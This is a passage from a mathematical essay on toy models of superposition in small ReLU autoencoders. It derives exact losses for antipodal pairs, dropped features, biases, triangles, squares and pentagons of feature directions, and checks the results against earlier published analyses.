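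As collisions become more common, the network should shrink the weight of the less important feature, giving up some accuracy on feature 2 to protect feature 1. Considering only −1 and 0 for this weight would miss this compromise.

But the weight does not shrink all the way to zero. At about −0.61, the best code jumps to one where feature 2 has a tiny positive weight. Some jump is unavoidable, whatever the importance, because a continuous change from opposite signs to the same sign would pass through a point where one weight is zero, and the kink rules out every such point as a minimum. So on the exact surface without a bias, the smooth shift that McGrath describes can cover only part of the distance between a paired and a dropped code.

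A local calculation at [1, 0] helps to explain why the jump is so large. Keep w₁ at 1 and give feature 2 a small negative weight of length c. When feature 2 is active alone, its error falls by 2c²/3 on average, an improvement with importance I and probability p(1 − p). In a collision, the output for feature 1 is too low by about cx₂, which adds c²/3 with probability p². The improvement is larger if 2I(1 − p) > p, or

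p < 2I/(1 + 2I)

Below this activity, moving w₂ from 0 to a small negative value lowers the loss at [1, 0]. The limit is 0.167 for I = 0.1 and 0.667 for I = 1. Letting w₁ increase at the same time lowers the loss slightly further and raises the limit to the smaller root of 9p² − 16(1 + 2I)p + 32I = 0, which is 0.182 for I = 0.1 and 0.781 for I = 1.

With I = 0.1, the surface begins to rise on the negative side of [1, 0] once p passes 0.182, but an opposite-sign code remains the best until p reaches 0.210. The test covers only very small weights, where the benefit and the damage both grow as c². For larger weights the damage grows more slowly, because the ReLU keeps the output for feature 1 from falling below zero. The error there is the smaller of x₁ and cx₂, and its mean square is c²/3 − c³/6. A moderately large weight can therefore lower the loss even when a very small one would raise it.

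When I is very small, the size of the jump has an exact value. The transition then happens at small p, where w₁ stays close to 1, and the change in loss from giving feature 2 a negative weight of length c is approximately

(Ip/3)(c⁴ − 2c²) + p²(c²/3 − c³/6)

At the transition, the lowest value of this expression over all nonzero c is zero, so pairing and dropping give the same loss. Dividing by pc² and setting both the result and its slope to zero gives p = 4Ic and c² − 4c + 2 = 0. The solution is c = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586, at p = (8 − 4√2)I ≈ 2.34I. The second feature's best weight jumps there from about −0.59 to almost zero, however unimportant the feature is. The network should therefore keep pairing the features somewhat past an activity of 2I, where pairing stops with the fixed codes.

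The next table compares the transitions with those from the fixed codes.

| Importance I | Fixed codes: pair is best below | All weights: opposite signs are best below | Best code just below | Best code just above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | p = 0.182 | p = 0.210 | [1.03, −0.61] | [1.00, 0.02] |
| 0.5 | p = 0.667 | p = 0.558 | [1.10, −0.96] | [0.86, 0.47] |
| 1 | p = 1 | p = 0.582 | [1.06, −1.06] | [0.71, 0.71] |

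The correction changes direction because freeing the weights lowers the loss of both the pair and the dropped-feature code, and which one improves more depends on I. At I = 0.1 the pair improves more, since shortening its second weight cuts its loss by more than a tenth at the transition, while the dropped-feature code can hardly improve. At I = 0.5 the dropped-feature code improves more, since raising its second weight from 0 to 0.47 cuts its loss by about a fifth.

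The tent-shaped region of the fixed-code diagram therefore loses its peak, while its lower boundaries shift only modestly. When the two features are equally important, the pair's advantage now ends at p = 0.582. Above that value, where three regions used to meet, there is a single same-sign minimum that turns gradually from one feature to the other as their relative importance changes.

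## What changes when the readout has a bias

The exact surface above is for a model without biases, but the networks Elhage and colleagues trained had a bias for each output. Adding a bias lowers the loss of both the dropped-feature code and the antipodal pair, and changes which codes are local minima. The derivations below still use the same two features in one dimension.

### Outputting a dropped feature's average

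With a bias, the network can output a dropped feature's mean, p/2, instead of zero, which saves the square of that mean. For W = [1, 0] the loss becomes

L[1, 0] = I(p/3 − p²/4)

Guo and colleagues derive the same optimum for any distribution of active values. The bias helps only because the features have a positive mean. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) leaves the bias out of a similar model because its features are symmetric around zero and its activation function is an odd power.

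For I ≤ 1, the pair without a bias now wins when (1 + I)p²/6 is less than I(p/3 − p²/4), which gives

p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

At equal importance, the threshold falls from 1 to 4/7. The shared-direction code also overtakes the fixed pair at 4/7, because its loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as the loss from dropping a feature and outputting its mean. For the on-or-off features of Shi and colleagues, outputting the mean of a dropped feature reduces its loss from p to p − p², and the threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

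This convention also changes the shape of the phase diagram. Without biases, the pair's tent-shaped region reaches p = 1. With mean outputs, it stops at p = 4/7, and above that the two regions where one feature is dropped share a border along I = 1. Elhage and colleagues do not say in their paper which convention their theoretical diagram follows, and they leave the formulas to a separate notebook, so the table below gives the thresholds for both.

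### A small positive bias helps the pair

If a dropped feature has its best bias, a fair comparison gives the pair a bias too. With W = [1, −1], we can add a small positive bias b to each output. For the input (0.6, 0.4) from the earlier worked example, the output is (0.2, 0) without a bias and (0.28, 0) with b = 0.08, so the squared error falls from 0.32 to 0.26.

In a collision, the output for the larger feature is too low by the value of the smaller one, so raising that output reduces the error. Each output has this shortfall only in the half of collisions where its feature is the larger, so its average shortfall over all collisions is ∫ x(1 − x) dx = 1/6. Its squared error therefore falls by 2b/6 per collision, or p²b/3 averaged over all inputs.

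The bias increases the loss on other inputs, but only in proportion to b². An empty input now produces b instead of zero. A feature active on its own comes out too high by b. If only the other feature is active, the ReLU still removes the interference unless that feature's value is below b. Elhage and colleagues also note that the loss on empty inputs is a penalty on positive biases.

Adding up the cases gives the exact loss of one output, before weighting by importance:

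f(b) = (1 − p)b² + pb³/3 + p²[(1 − b)³/3 − (1 − b)⁴/6]

For small b this is approximately p²/6 − p²b/3 + (1 − p)b², which has its minimum at

b ≈ p²/(6(1 − p))

At p = 0.5 the estimated best bias is 0.083, and solving the exact equation gives 0.079. This bias lowers the loss per output from 0.0417 to 0.0383, or by 8%. At p = 0.1 the best bias is about 0.002 and lowers the loss by 0.2%, so a bias hardly helps the pair when features are sparse. The best bias is the same for both outputs whatever their importance, because importance only multiplies f.

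The next table compares the thresholds, with the weights still fixed at [1, 0] and [1, −1].

| Importance I | No biases: pair wins below | Mean output for the dropped feature only | Best biases for both codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | p = 0.182 | p = 0.160 | p = 0.161 |
| 0.5 | p = 0.667 | p = 0.444 | p = 0.465 |
| 1 | p = 1 | p = 0.571 | p = 0.627 |

A bias changes the results mostly by letting the model output the mean of a feature it drops. The pair's own bias offsets some of this advantage when the two features are equally important, but almost none of it at I = 0.1, where the threshold lies in sparser data.

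A negative bias would make this pair worse, since its outputs are never too high. Negative biases become useful with five or more features in two dimensions. A sufficiently negative bias would hold one feature's output at zero without affecting its partner's, because each bias enters only one output. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, tested something close to this in a larger autoencoder, with 16 features in four dimensions and two of the features fixed in opposite directions. They trained the readout to suppress one of the two, then restored only that output's bias. The output's score for detecting the feature, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.505 to 0.815, which showed that the signal had still been there, below the ReLU's threshold.

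### A circle of equally good linear codes

With a linear readout and equal importance, as calculated earlier, every W of length 1 has the same loss, p/3 − p²/4. These weights form a circle, and the biases that go with them are

bᵢ = (p/2)(1 − wᵢ(w₁ + w₂))

At [1, 0], the dropped-feature code, the biases are 0 and p/2, so the model outputs the mean of the feature it drops. At [1/√2, 1/√2], the shared-direction code, both biases are zero, which is why this code stood out on the loss surface of the model without a bias. At [1/√2, −1/√2], where the two features point in opposite directions, both biases are p/2.

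Training runs in *Even Smaller Models of Superposition* are consistent with this. With dense data and equally important features, the notebook's linear model ended at different angles in different runs, but with about the same error. With importances of 1 and 0.1, it represented the more important feature, and its bias for the other ended at about 0.5, the mean of the dense data. At S = 0.8, where the mean is 0.1, that bias was closer to zero, as expected.

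The notebook also reports that runs with sparse data and equal importance ended in quite different places. It attributes this to local minima, but the linear model's expected loss has no local minima that aren't global. Every point on the circle is a global minimum, so the starting weights and the particular sample of 1,000 inputs are enough to determine where a run stops.

Restoring the ReLU with the same weights and biases can only lower the loss. The true value is never negative, so replacing a negative output with zero always brings it closer to that value. Points on the circle, which had equal loss without the ReLU, no longer all have the same loss.

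At the shared-direction and dropped-feature codes no output is ever negative, so the loss there stays at p/3 − p²/4. At points between them where both weights are positive and w₁ is larger, the first output on an empty input is b₁ = −(p/2)w₂(w₁ − w₂) before the ReLU. This is negative, and the ReLU corrects it to zero. For S strictly between 0 and 1, empty inputs have positive probability, so the loss at every such point is lower than at either code. These points come arbitrarily close to both codes, so neither code is a local minimum at equal importance once the biases are free.

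For the shared-direction code, adding a readout bias reverses the result Gerraty found without one. The network can now lower the loss by turning the weights and adjusting the biases at the same time.

The next table gives the loss at several points on the circle at p = 0.5, using the linear model's biases.

| W | Loss with a linear readout | Loss with the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 0] | 0.1042 | 0.1042 |
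| [0.87, 0.50] | 0.1042 | 0.1036 |
| [0.71, 0.71] | 0.1042 | 0.1042 |
| [0.87, −0.50] | 0.1042 | 0.0991 |
| [0.71, −0.71] | 0.1042 | 0.0970 |

Clipping helps much more when the weights have opposite signs, because the interference from a single active feature is then negative.

When the data are completely dense (S = 0), the loss is almost constant around the circle. The ReLU still clips a few outputs, but a direct calculation shows that this lowers the loss by less than 0.1% anywhere on the circle. The direction of W therefore hardly matters, which fits the notebook's dense ReLU run, where the result resembled the linear model's. Elhage and colleagues also observed that larger networks trained on dense data represent features in arbitrary directions.

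### The crossing at S ≈ 0.418 disappears

The circle matters more for the comparison at equal importance. At W = [1/√2, −1/√2], with both biases at p/2, an output is negative whenever the other feature's value exceeds its own by more than p. This happens with positive probability for every p between 0 and 1, so the opposite-direction code always has a loss strictly below p/3 − p²/4 and beats both the shared-direction code and the dropped-feature code. The crossing at S* ≈ 0.418, which is exact for the model without biases, has no counterpart when the biases are free.

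For a pair with equal lengths and equal biases, the integral still has a closed form. Write t for the ratio b/w², with t between 0 and 1. The loss is a quadratic function of w², and choosing the best length leaves

L = 2(p/3 − B²/Q), with w² = B/Q

B = p/3 − p²/4 + pt/2 + p²(1 − t)⁴/24

Q = p/3 − p²/6 + p(1 − p)t + (1 − p + p²)t² + p(1 − p)t³/3 − p²(1 − t)⁴/12

Setting t = 0 gives the earlier formula for the pair without a bias. Searching over t gives the best pair at each activity.

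| Activity p | Dropped or shared-direction code | Best pair without a bias | Best pair with a bias | Its weights | Its biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | [1.01, −1.01] | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.1042 | 0.0813 | 0.0763 | [0.97, −0.97] | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.1100 | 0.1159 | 0.0989 | [0.87, −0.87] | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.1108 | 0.1558 | 0.1081 | [0.76, −0.76] | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.1067 | 0.2000 | 0.1062 | [0.72, −0.72] | 0.40 |
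| 1 | 0.0833 | 0.2917 | 0.0833 | [0.71, −0.71] | 0.50 |

With a bias, the best weights get shorter as collisions become more common, rather than longer as they do without one, because the bias makes up for the outputs that collisions leave too low. As p rises, the pair gradually changes from a switch between two features into an ordinary linear code, whose output is the mean plus half the difference between the features. At p = 0.8, the pair's advantage over the other two codes is less than 1%.

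Equal lengths are not always best, either. At p = 0.8, the weights [0.90, −0.45] with biases of 0.23 and 0.48 give a loss of 0.1057, slightly below the 0.1062 in the table. Unequal weights also do better close to p = 1, where clipping lowers their loss slightly but doesn't help equal weights. So the table shows the best symmetric pair, which is not the best code overall when the data is dense.

### When one feature matters less

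When the features have unequal importance, the bias has the opposite effect on the dropped-feature code, [1, 0]. It can make this code a local minimum, which it never is without a bias.

A bias of p/2 removes the kink at w₂ = 0 by raising the output for feature 2 above the corner of the ReLU. If w₂ changes from zero to a small ε, the error in feature 2 falls by I(p/3 − p²/4)ε². But feature 2 then begins to interfere with feature 1, which adds an error that is also proportional to ε². The network can reduce this error by adjusting w₁ and b₁, but cannot remove it.

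At p = 0.5, after those adjustments, the added error is about 0.057ε² for a negative weight and larger for a positive one. The gain is 0.104Iε². Dropping feature 2 is therefore a local minimum when its importance I is below about 0.55, because even a faint representation of it then adds more error than it removes. At p = 0.1 the limit is about 0.10.

But a code that is a local minimum may not have the lowest loss. At p = 0.15 and I = 0.1, for example, dropping feature 2 is a local minimum, yet the fixed pair has a lower loss.

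This keeps the transition abrupt for the less important feature. At I = 0.5, dropping that feature is a local minimum once p exceeds about 0.46. Up to p = 0.465, the pair [1, −1] with its best biases has lower loss than dropping, and optimizing the pair's weights as well can only extend that range. Dropping is therefore a local minimum at the point where another code matches its loss, so the best weights have to jump.

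### Which thresholds depend on the convention

Each threshold for fixed codes is exact for the codes it compares. The condition p < 2I/(1 + I) is correct if neither code has a bias, and p < 4I/(2 + 5I) is correct if only the dropped feature has one. Neither condition gives the point at which a network with free weights and biases should change codes. At equal importance, the dropped-feature code gives such a network no advantage at any sparsity strictly between 0 and 1, so the values 1, 4/7 and 0.627 in the thresholds table all result from restricting the choice of codes.

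The convention matters much less when the data is sparse. At I = 0.1, the three thresholds for fixed codes lie between 0.160 and 0.182. At p = 0.1 with equal importance, the pair's loss is about a ninth of the loss from dropping a feature, even when the dropped feature is output at its mean.

None of the published formulas discussed so far covers two features with free weights, free biases and collisions. McGrath and Gerraty leave out the bias. Chen and colleagues derive a closed formula that includes both weights and biases, but only for inputs with exactly one active feature, so it leaves out the loss from collisions. Guo and colleagues optimise length and bias together for the features that a large network represents, but they approximate the interference as Gaussian noise. This approximation is reasonable when many features contribute to the interference, but poor when it comes from a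 single feature that is usually zero.

The same method would give the missing formula. Each output still switches on along one straight line, which the bias shifts away from the origin, so the integrals remain elementary. There are more cases, because the two outputs now switch on along different lines and each line can cross the square of possible inputs in several ways.

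## Three and four features in two dimensions

With a second hidden dimension, two features can be perpendicular or opposite. Because perpendicular features don't interfere, much of the one-dimensional calculation carries over. Elhage and colleagues repeat their comparison of fixed codes, this time with three features in two dimensions. Two features have importance 1, and the third, again called the "extra" feature, has importance I.

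### Four candidate codes

A hidden layer of two numbers can't record three independent inputs, so the input can always change in some direction without changing the hidden layer. Elhage and colleagues name each code by that direction. For example, W ⊥ [0, 1, 1] means that raising features 2 and 3 by the same amount leaves the hidden layer unchanged. Then W₂ + W₃ = 0, so these two features form an antipodal pair, and only feature 1 uses the other dimension.

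The ignored direction does not fix the lengths of the weights. The losses below are for stored features of length 1 and no biases.

| Direction ignored | Code | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0, 1] | Drop the extra feature | I·p/3 |
| [1, 0, 0] or [0, 1, 0] | Drop one of the other two | p/3 |
| [0, 1, 1] or [1, 0, 1] | Pair the extra feature with one of the others | (1 + I)p²/6 |
| [1, 1, 0] | Pair the other two and give the extra feature its own dimension | p²/3 |

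Each loss comes from a single dimension, because a feature with its own dimension has no error. The loss from a pair is p²/6 times the sum of its two importances, because the mean square of the smaller of two uniform values is 1/6. In the last row both importances are 1, so I does not appear.

Guo and colleagues use the same construction in a layer of any width m. They give m features perpendicular directions and point one more feature opposite the last of them. Comparing p with p², as in one dimension, they conclude that storing only m features is never optimal when features are rare.

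### The regions of the diagram

For p below 1, dropping one of the two ordinary features is never the best choice, which leaves three codes. Dropping one adds p/3 to the loss, while pairing them adds only p²/3, and the extra feature gets its own dimension either way.

If I is below 1, pairing the extra feature with one of the others costs less than pairing the other two. The remaining choice is whether to drop the extra feature, and pairing has the lower loss when

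p < 2I/(1 + I)

This is the same threshold as for two features in one dimension. If I is above 1, the best code pairs the two ordinary features at any sparsity.

| Importance of the extra feature | Activity | Best of the four codes |
|---|---|---|
| I < 1 | p > 2I/(1 + I) | Drop it |
| I < 1 | p < 2I/(1 + I) | Pair it with another feature |
| I > 1 | Any p below 1 | Give it its own dimension |

On the left half of the diagram, the boundary is therefore the left side of the earlier tent. The right side of the tent has become a vertical line at I = 1. In one dimension, an extra feature of importance 2 gets the dimension to itself only when p is above 0.667, because the other feature is then lost completely. With two dimensions, the other two features can share one, so the extra feature gets its own dimension at every p.

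The line is vertical because the codes on either side both have losses proportional to p², so sparsity cancels when we compare them. Only the sum of the paired features' importances matters, so the best pair is the two least important features.

At p = 0.5, the lowest loss is the same as in one dimension until I = 1 and stays at 1/12 after that. The corner at I = 1 makes this a first-order transition between the fixed codes. It arises because the three features are interchangeable at I = 1, so the codes on either side of that line are the same code with the features renamed.

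If a dropped feature's output is its mean, dropping one of the ordinary features gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4, which, as in one dimension, is lower than the fixed pair's when p > 4/7. This is then the best code where I > 1 and p > 4/7. The extra feature has its own dimension in that region under either convention, so a diagram coloured by what happens to the extra feature would look the same there.

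The list also omits a code that maps [1, −1, 0] to zero, so the two ordinary features share a direction instead of opposing each other. Without biases, this is the earlier shared-direction code plus a dedicated dimension. Its loss is also p/3 − p²/4, so it too has a lower loss than the fixed pair when p > 4/7.

### The equilateral triangle

Elhage and colleagues mention one more code but did not consider it: W ⊥ [1, 1, 1], which puts all three features in superposition. If its three directions have equal lengths, they are 120° apart and form an equilateral triangle. At length 1, any two of them have an inner product of −1/2.

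Shi and colleagues use this arrangement as an example of exact recovery. If only one feature is active, with value x, the other two outputs are −x/2 before the ReLU and zero after it. If all three features have the same value, their contributions to the hidden layer cancel, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one in which every feature is zero.

The loss needs the cost of inputs between these two extremes. Take two active features with values x and y and an inner product of −c. The readout for the first is ReLU(x − cy), which is too low by the smaller of x and cy. The mean square of this error is c²/3 − c³/6, as in the earlier calculation for a short negative weight. The second feature has the same average error, so together they cost

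c²(2 − c)/3

For an antipodal pair, c = 1 and the loss is 1/3. For two corners of the triangle, c = 1/2 and the loss is 1/8. An inactive third feature adds nothing to the loss because it receives only negative interference.

When all three features are active, each output is too low by either the feature's own value or the average A of the other two values, whichever is smaller. For a given A, the mean square of this error is A² − 2A³/3. The averages of A² and A³ are 7/24 and 3/16, so the mean squared error is 7/24 − 1/8 = 1/6 per feature and 1/2 in total.

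There are three ways to have exactly two active features, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three are active with probability p³. At equal importance the triangle's total loss is

L = (3/8)p²(1 − p) + p³/2 = 3p²/8 + p³/8

If two features share one dimension as a pair and the third has the other dimension to itself, the loss is p²/3, which is lower than the triangle's by p²(1 + 3p)/24 at every p. The triangle's loss is 12.5% higher when features are very rare and 50% higher when they are always active.

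An example with two active features, at values 0.6 and 0.4, shows where the difference comes from. In the triangle, the outputs are 0.4 and 0.1, so the squared error is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13 whichever two features are active. The other code has a squared error of 0.32 if the active features are the pair that shares a dimension, and zero if one of them has its own dimension. Its average error over the three possible choices of active features is 0.107. This is lower than the triangle's because only one of the three choices causes interference, although that interference is worse than in the triangle.

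Omitting the triangle from the list does not change the diagram at other importances either. With importances 1, 1 and I, the triangle's loss is (2 + I)(3p² + p³)/24. This is always more than the (1 + I)p²/6 from pairing the extra feature when I is below 1, and always more than p²/3 when I is above 1.

### Why less total overlap does not help

The triangle does have a lower sum of squared inner products between different directions. Shi and colleagues review a lower bound on this sum, which is d(d − m)/m for d directions of length 1 in m dimensions when each pair counts twice. For three directions in a plane, the bound is 1.5. The triangle reaches it, while two opposite directions plus a perpendicular one have a sum of 2.

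For a linear readout, this sum would be the right thing to minimise. Interference between two active features would add 2c²/3 to the squared error, which comes to 2/3 for the one pair and 3 × 1/6 = 1/2 for the triangle. But the ReLU prevents an output from falling below zero, so interference can never reduce a feature's output by more than the feature's own value. This lowers the error from each pair by c³/3, which is half the error when the two features are exactly opposite but only a quarter at 120°. Concentrating the interference in one pair is therefore better than spreading it over three.

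### Two local minima in the sparse limit

The comparison so far covers two shapes, but as p tends to 0, the calculation extends to every code with three features in two dimensions.

In that limit, a good code must reconstruct inputs with one active feature almost exactly, because any error that persists on them adds a loss proportional to p. The stored features must therefore have lengths close to 1, biases close to zero and no significant positive overlap. The codes that meet these conditions are then ranked by their loss on collisions. At equal importance, this loss is p² times the sum of c²(2 − c)/3 over the three pairs of features.

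The three angles between neighbouring directions add up to 360°, and none may be less than 90°. The triangle divides the circle evenly, so by symmetry its loss is flat there. If its angles change by small amounts η₁, η₂ and η₃ (in radians, adding up to zero), the sum rises from 3/8 by approximately

(η₁² + η₂² + η₃²)/48

The triangle is therefore a local minimum.

For the pair plus a dedicated dimension, the angles are 90°, 90° and 180°. Increasing the two right angles by α and β reduces the third angle by α + β, and the sum becomes approximately

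1/3 + (2/3)(α² + β²) − (α + β)²/6

Opening the pair reduces the loss from its own collisions (the last term). But it also makes the dedicated feature interfere with both of the others, which adds at least twice as much loss as the opening removes. So this code is also a local minimum, and it has the lower loss.

It also has the lowest loss of any code in this limit. If any two features are perpendicular, the other two overlaps satisfy c² + c′² = 1, and the sum is (2 − c³ − c′³)/3, which is at least 1/3 and equals 1/3 only when one of the overlaps is 1. If no two features are perpendicular, the only stationary points are the triangle and a saddle point between it and each of the three possible pairs, and all of these have a loss above 1/3.

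The same bound holds when the features have unequal importance. The loss from each collision is multiplied by the average importance of the two features, and replacing every average with the smallest one can only lower the total. So for any fixed I above zero, no code can do better than pairing the two least important features. The fixed-code diagram is therefore correct for sparse data, even though it includes only four codes.

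The triangle is a very shallow local minimum. If we start at the pair and widen both right angles at the same rate, the sum rises from 0.3333 to 0.37508 at about 117.5°, then falls to 0.375 at 120°, where the features form the triangle. Narrowing two of the triangle's angles by about 2.5° each is enough to reach the saddle point, where the sum is only 0.02% higher than at the triangle.

Triple collisions make the valley even shallower as p rises. With the lengths fixed at 1 and no biases, the coefficient 1/48 becomes (1 − 9p)/48, and the triangle stops being a local minimum at p = 1/9. Letting the lengths adjust partly offsets this.

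### The remark that the triangle is optimal

Elhage and colleagues write that, unsurprisingly, an equilateral triangle is the optimal arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse features. They give no calculation for this case, but argue more generally that the best direction to ignore is the one in which all features are active together.

Ignoring [1, 1, 1] causes errors even on inputs with only two active features, because these also lie largely along that direction. In sparse data, such inputs are far more common than inputs with all three features active, whose rarity makes that argument plausible. Ignoring [1, 1, 0] causes errors only when one particular pair is active.

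The remark could be read as applying only to codes where every two features overlap, which would exclude a dedicated dimension. It would still be wrong for very sparse features, because an antipodal pair moved a degree or two away from exactly opposite satisfies that condition and has a loss close to p²/3.

For denser data, the answer depends on the bias. Without biases, the triangle remains worse even after its length is optimised. With a common squared length q, its loss is a quadratic function of q, and the lowest value is

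L = p − p(32 − 23p + 2p²)²/(64(16 − 17p + 4p²))

Adding biases can reverse this order. The next table compares the triangle, at its best common length and bias, with the best symmetric pair from the previous calculation plus a dedicated dimension for the third feature. A numerical search over the exact integral gave the triangle's length and bias. All three features have importance 1.

| Activity p | Triangle, no bias | Pair and own dimension, no bias | Triangle with bias | Pair and own dimension with bias |
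|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0038 | 0.0033 | 0.0037 | 0.0033 |
| 0.3 | 0.0340 | 0.0296 | 0.0327 | 0.0293 |
| 0.5 | 0.0947 | 0.0813 | 0.0776 | 0.0763 |
| 0.6 | 0.1365 | 0.1159 | 0.0940 | 0.0989 |
| 0.8 | 0.2420 | 0.2000 | 0.1028 | 0.1062 |

The losses of the two codes with biases cross at about p = 0.52. Above that, the triangle has the lower loss, by about 5% at p = 0.6. At p = 0.8, its loss is also lower than the 0.1057 of the pair with unequal weights found earlier.

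The triangle is at a particular disadvantage without biases because its hidden layer contains no information about an equal increase in all three features. Dense features have a large common mean, which a bias can supply. In a linear model with biases, every ignored direction would add the same amount to the loss, p/3 − p²/4, so the ranking of the codes depends on how much the ReLU improves each one, and at these densities it improves the triangle more.

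So with biases, the remark holds for this comparison when each feature is active more than about half the time, though an irregular arrangement might do better than the triangle there. In sparse data, where superposition helps most, the triangle is only the second-best local minimum.

Elhage and colleagues give indirect evidence from networks trained on the three-feature problem. They coloured a diagram of the results by the length and overlap of the extra feature. In principle, this can distinguish a triangle from a pair, since a feature's squared overlaps with the others add up to 1/2 in the triangle and 1 in the pair. Elhage and colleagues discuss the diagram only as evidence for sharp changes between strategies and do not report whether triangles appeared at equal importance.

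"Toy Models of Superposition" found triangles in networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions. It detected them by measuring each feature's dimensionality, defined as the squared length of the feature's vector divided by the sum of the squared projections of all feature vectors, including its own, onto its direction. A dedicated feature has dimensionality 1, a member of a pair has 1/2 and a corner of a triangle has 2/3. Features in the trained networks clustered at both 1/2 and 2/3. Because hundreds of features share the dimensions in those networks, the clusters don't show whether three features alone are better represented by a triangle or by a pair plus a dedicated feature. Total dimensionality doesn't distinguish the two codes either, since it is 2 for both.

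If a single training run ended in a triangle, that would also be weak evidence that the triangle is optimal, particularly with two hidden dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found gradient descent much harder with two hidden dimensions than with three. For their experiments with five features, they had to fit each model several times and keep the solution with the lowest loss.

### Four features as two pairs

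A fourth feature fits opposite the one that had its own dimension. The four directions then form a square, with two antipodal pairs at right angles. Neither pair interferes with the other, so at equal importance the loss is

L = 2 × p²/3 = 2p²/3

If the four importances differ, the loss is p²/6 times their sum. So when every length is 1, the loss doesn't depend on which features are paired.

Adding the fourth feature affects only the feature opposite it, so the problem is again one-dimensional and the earlier thresholds for pairing or dropping a feature apply unchanged.

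The square is the only arrangement of four features that avoids positive overlap, whereas three features can avoid it in many ways. Four directions have four angles between neighbours, which must add up to 360°, so if none is less than 90°, all of them must be exactly 90°. The square is therefore the best code for four equally important features as p tends to 0. Its squared overlaps add up to 4, the lower bound reviewed by Shi and colleagues. So for four features, unlike three, the code with the lowest loss also has the least total squared overlap.

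Chen and colleagues find the same arrangement in their exact loss for inputs with one active feature. For two hidden dimensions, they prove that a square with lengths of 1 and biases of zero is a critical point, where the gradient of the loss is zero. With four features, the square's loss on these inputs is exactly zero. The triangle and the pair with a dedicated dimension also have zero loss on such inputs, so which of those two has the lower loss overall depends on collisions.

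### Why four is the limit

With five directions in a plane, at least two neighbours must be 72° or less apart, so at least two features have a positive overlap. *Regular two-distance sets* (Casazza, Tran and Tremain, 2019) proves the general result that at most 2n nonzero vectors in n dimensions can have inner products that are all zero or negative. If every inner product must be strictly negative, the limit is n + 1. In the plane these limits are four and three, so the triangle has the most features that can all interfere negatively with one another.

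Their proof removes one vector and projects the others onto the space perpendicular to it. The projection subtracts from each remaining inner product the product of two numbers, neither of them positive, so no inner product can become positive. Only a vector exactly opposite the removed one can project to zero, and there is at most one such vector. Each dimension therefore adds room for at most two vectors, the removed vector and its opposite.

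The limit matters because the ReLU does not remove positive interference. Without a bias, if two features overlap by d > 0 and only one is active, with value x, the model outputs dx for the other instead of zero. The squared error in this case averages d²/3, and the case occurs with probability of order p. The overlap therefore adds a loss of order p, as dropping a feature does, while collisions within a pair add a loss of order p².

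Trying to fit a fifth feature into the square shows the size of the problem. Give it length ℓ and any direction. The squares of its positive overlaps with the other four always add up to ℓ², and each overlap causes errors both ways, so for small p the interference costs 2ℓ²p/3. The error in the fifth feature itself costs (1 − ℓ²)²p/3. Together they come to

(1 + ℓ⁴)p/3

This loss is more than p/3, the loss from dropping the fifth feature, for every length above zero, and it reaches 2p/3 at full length. When features are rare, a fifth feature can therefore lower the loss only if the other four move or the biases become negative.

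## Five or more features in two dimensions at extreme sparsity

A fifth feature in the plane must overlap positively with another, which adds a loss of order p. For very rare features, this loss is larger than the loss from collisions, so we can compare codes using only inputs with one active feature.

### One active feature at a time

Because almost all inputs are empty and positive biases add loss on them, the best biases in the limit are zero or negative. What remains is the loss from inputs with one active feature:

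L ≈ p Σᵢ [ ∫₀¹ (x − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²x + bᵢ))² dx + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ∫₀¹ ReLU((Wᵢ·Wⱼ)x + bⱼ)² dx ]

The first integral is the error in the active feature. The others measure leaks, the outputs that the active feature produces for inactive ones. Apart from the factor p in front, the formula contains only the lengths of the vectors, the angles between them and the biases, so the best code no longer depends on sparsity.

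If every stored feature has length 1 and no bias, the first integral is zero and only the leaks remain. Elhage and colleagues compare this case to the Thomson problem of placing electrons on a sphere to minimize their total repulsion energy. Here the features are the points on the sphere, and only those less than 90° apart repel each other.

### A pentagon worked by hand

Five features spaced at equal angles are 72° apart. Each has two neighbours at 72° and two more distant features at 144°. The overlap at 144° is negative, so the ReLU removes it. The overlap at 72° is positive, and for vectors of length 1 it equals c = cos 72° ≈ 0.309.

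Without a bias, a feature with value x produces an output of cx for each neighbour. The mean square of this leak is c²/3, and each of the five features leaks onto two others, so the total loss is 10c²p/3 ≈ 0.318p. Storing four features as a square and dropping the fifth gives a loss of p/3 ≈ 0.333p, so this pentagon is only slightly better.

A negative bias can remove the leak. If each vector has squared length q and the bias is b, the leak disappears even for a fully active neighbour when cq + b = 0, and a fully active feature produces the correct output of 1 when q + b = 1. Solving both equations gives q = 1/(1 − c) ≈ 1.447 and b ≈ −0.447.

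Suppose one feature is active at 0.8. Its own output is 1.447 × 0.8 − 0.447 ≈ 0.711, which is too low by 0.089. Each neighbour's output is 0.447 × 0.8 − 0.447 ≈ −0.089 before the ReLU and zero after it. If the feature is active at only 0.2, its own output is also negative before the ReLU, so the model outputs zero for every feature.

In general, the output is zero for values below c and too low by 0.447(1 − x) for values above it. The mean squared error per feature is therefore

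c³/3 + 0.447²(1 − c)³/3 = c³/3 + c²(1 − c)/3 = c²/3

because 0.447 is c/(1 − c). For five features this comes to 5c²p/3 ≈ 0.159p, half the loss of the pentagon without a bias and less than half the loss from dropping a feature.

The vectors have to be longer than 1 because the bias lowers a feature's own output as well as the leaks. At length 1, a bias of −0.447 would reduce a fully active feature's output to 0.553. Elhage and colleagues give the same explanation for why their trained pentagons lie outside the unit circle, but the length they give, 1/(1 − b), isn't exact. The squared length must be 1 − b for a fully active feature to come out at 1.

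| Pentagon | Squared length | Bias | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 1, no bias | 1 | 0 | 0.318p |
| Best length, no bias | 0.840 | 0 | 0.267p |
| Leaks cut off completely | 1.447 | −0.447 | 0.159p |
| Best length and bias | 1.370 | −0.282 | 0.079p |

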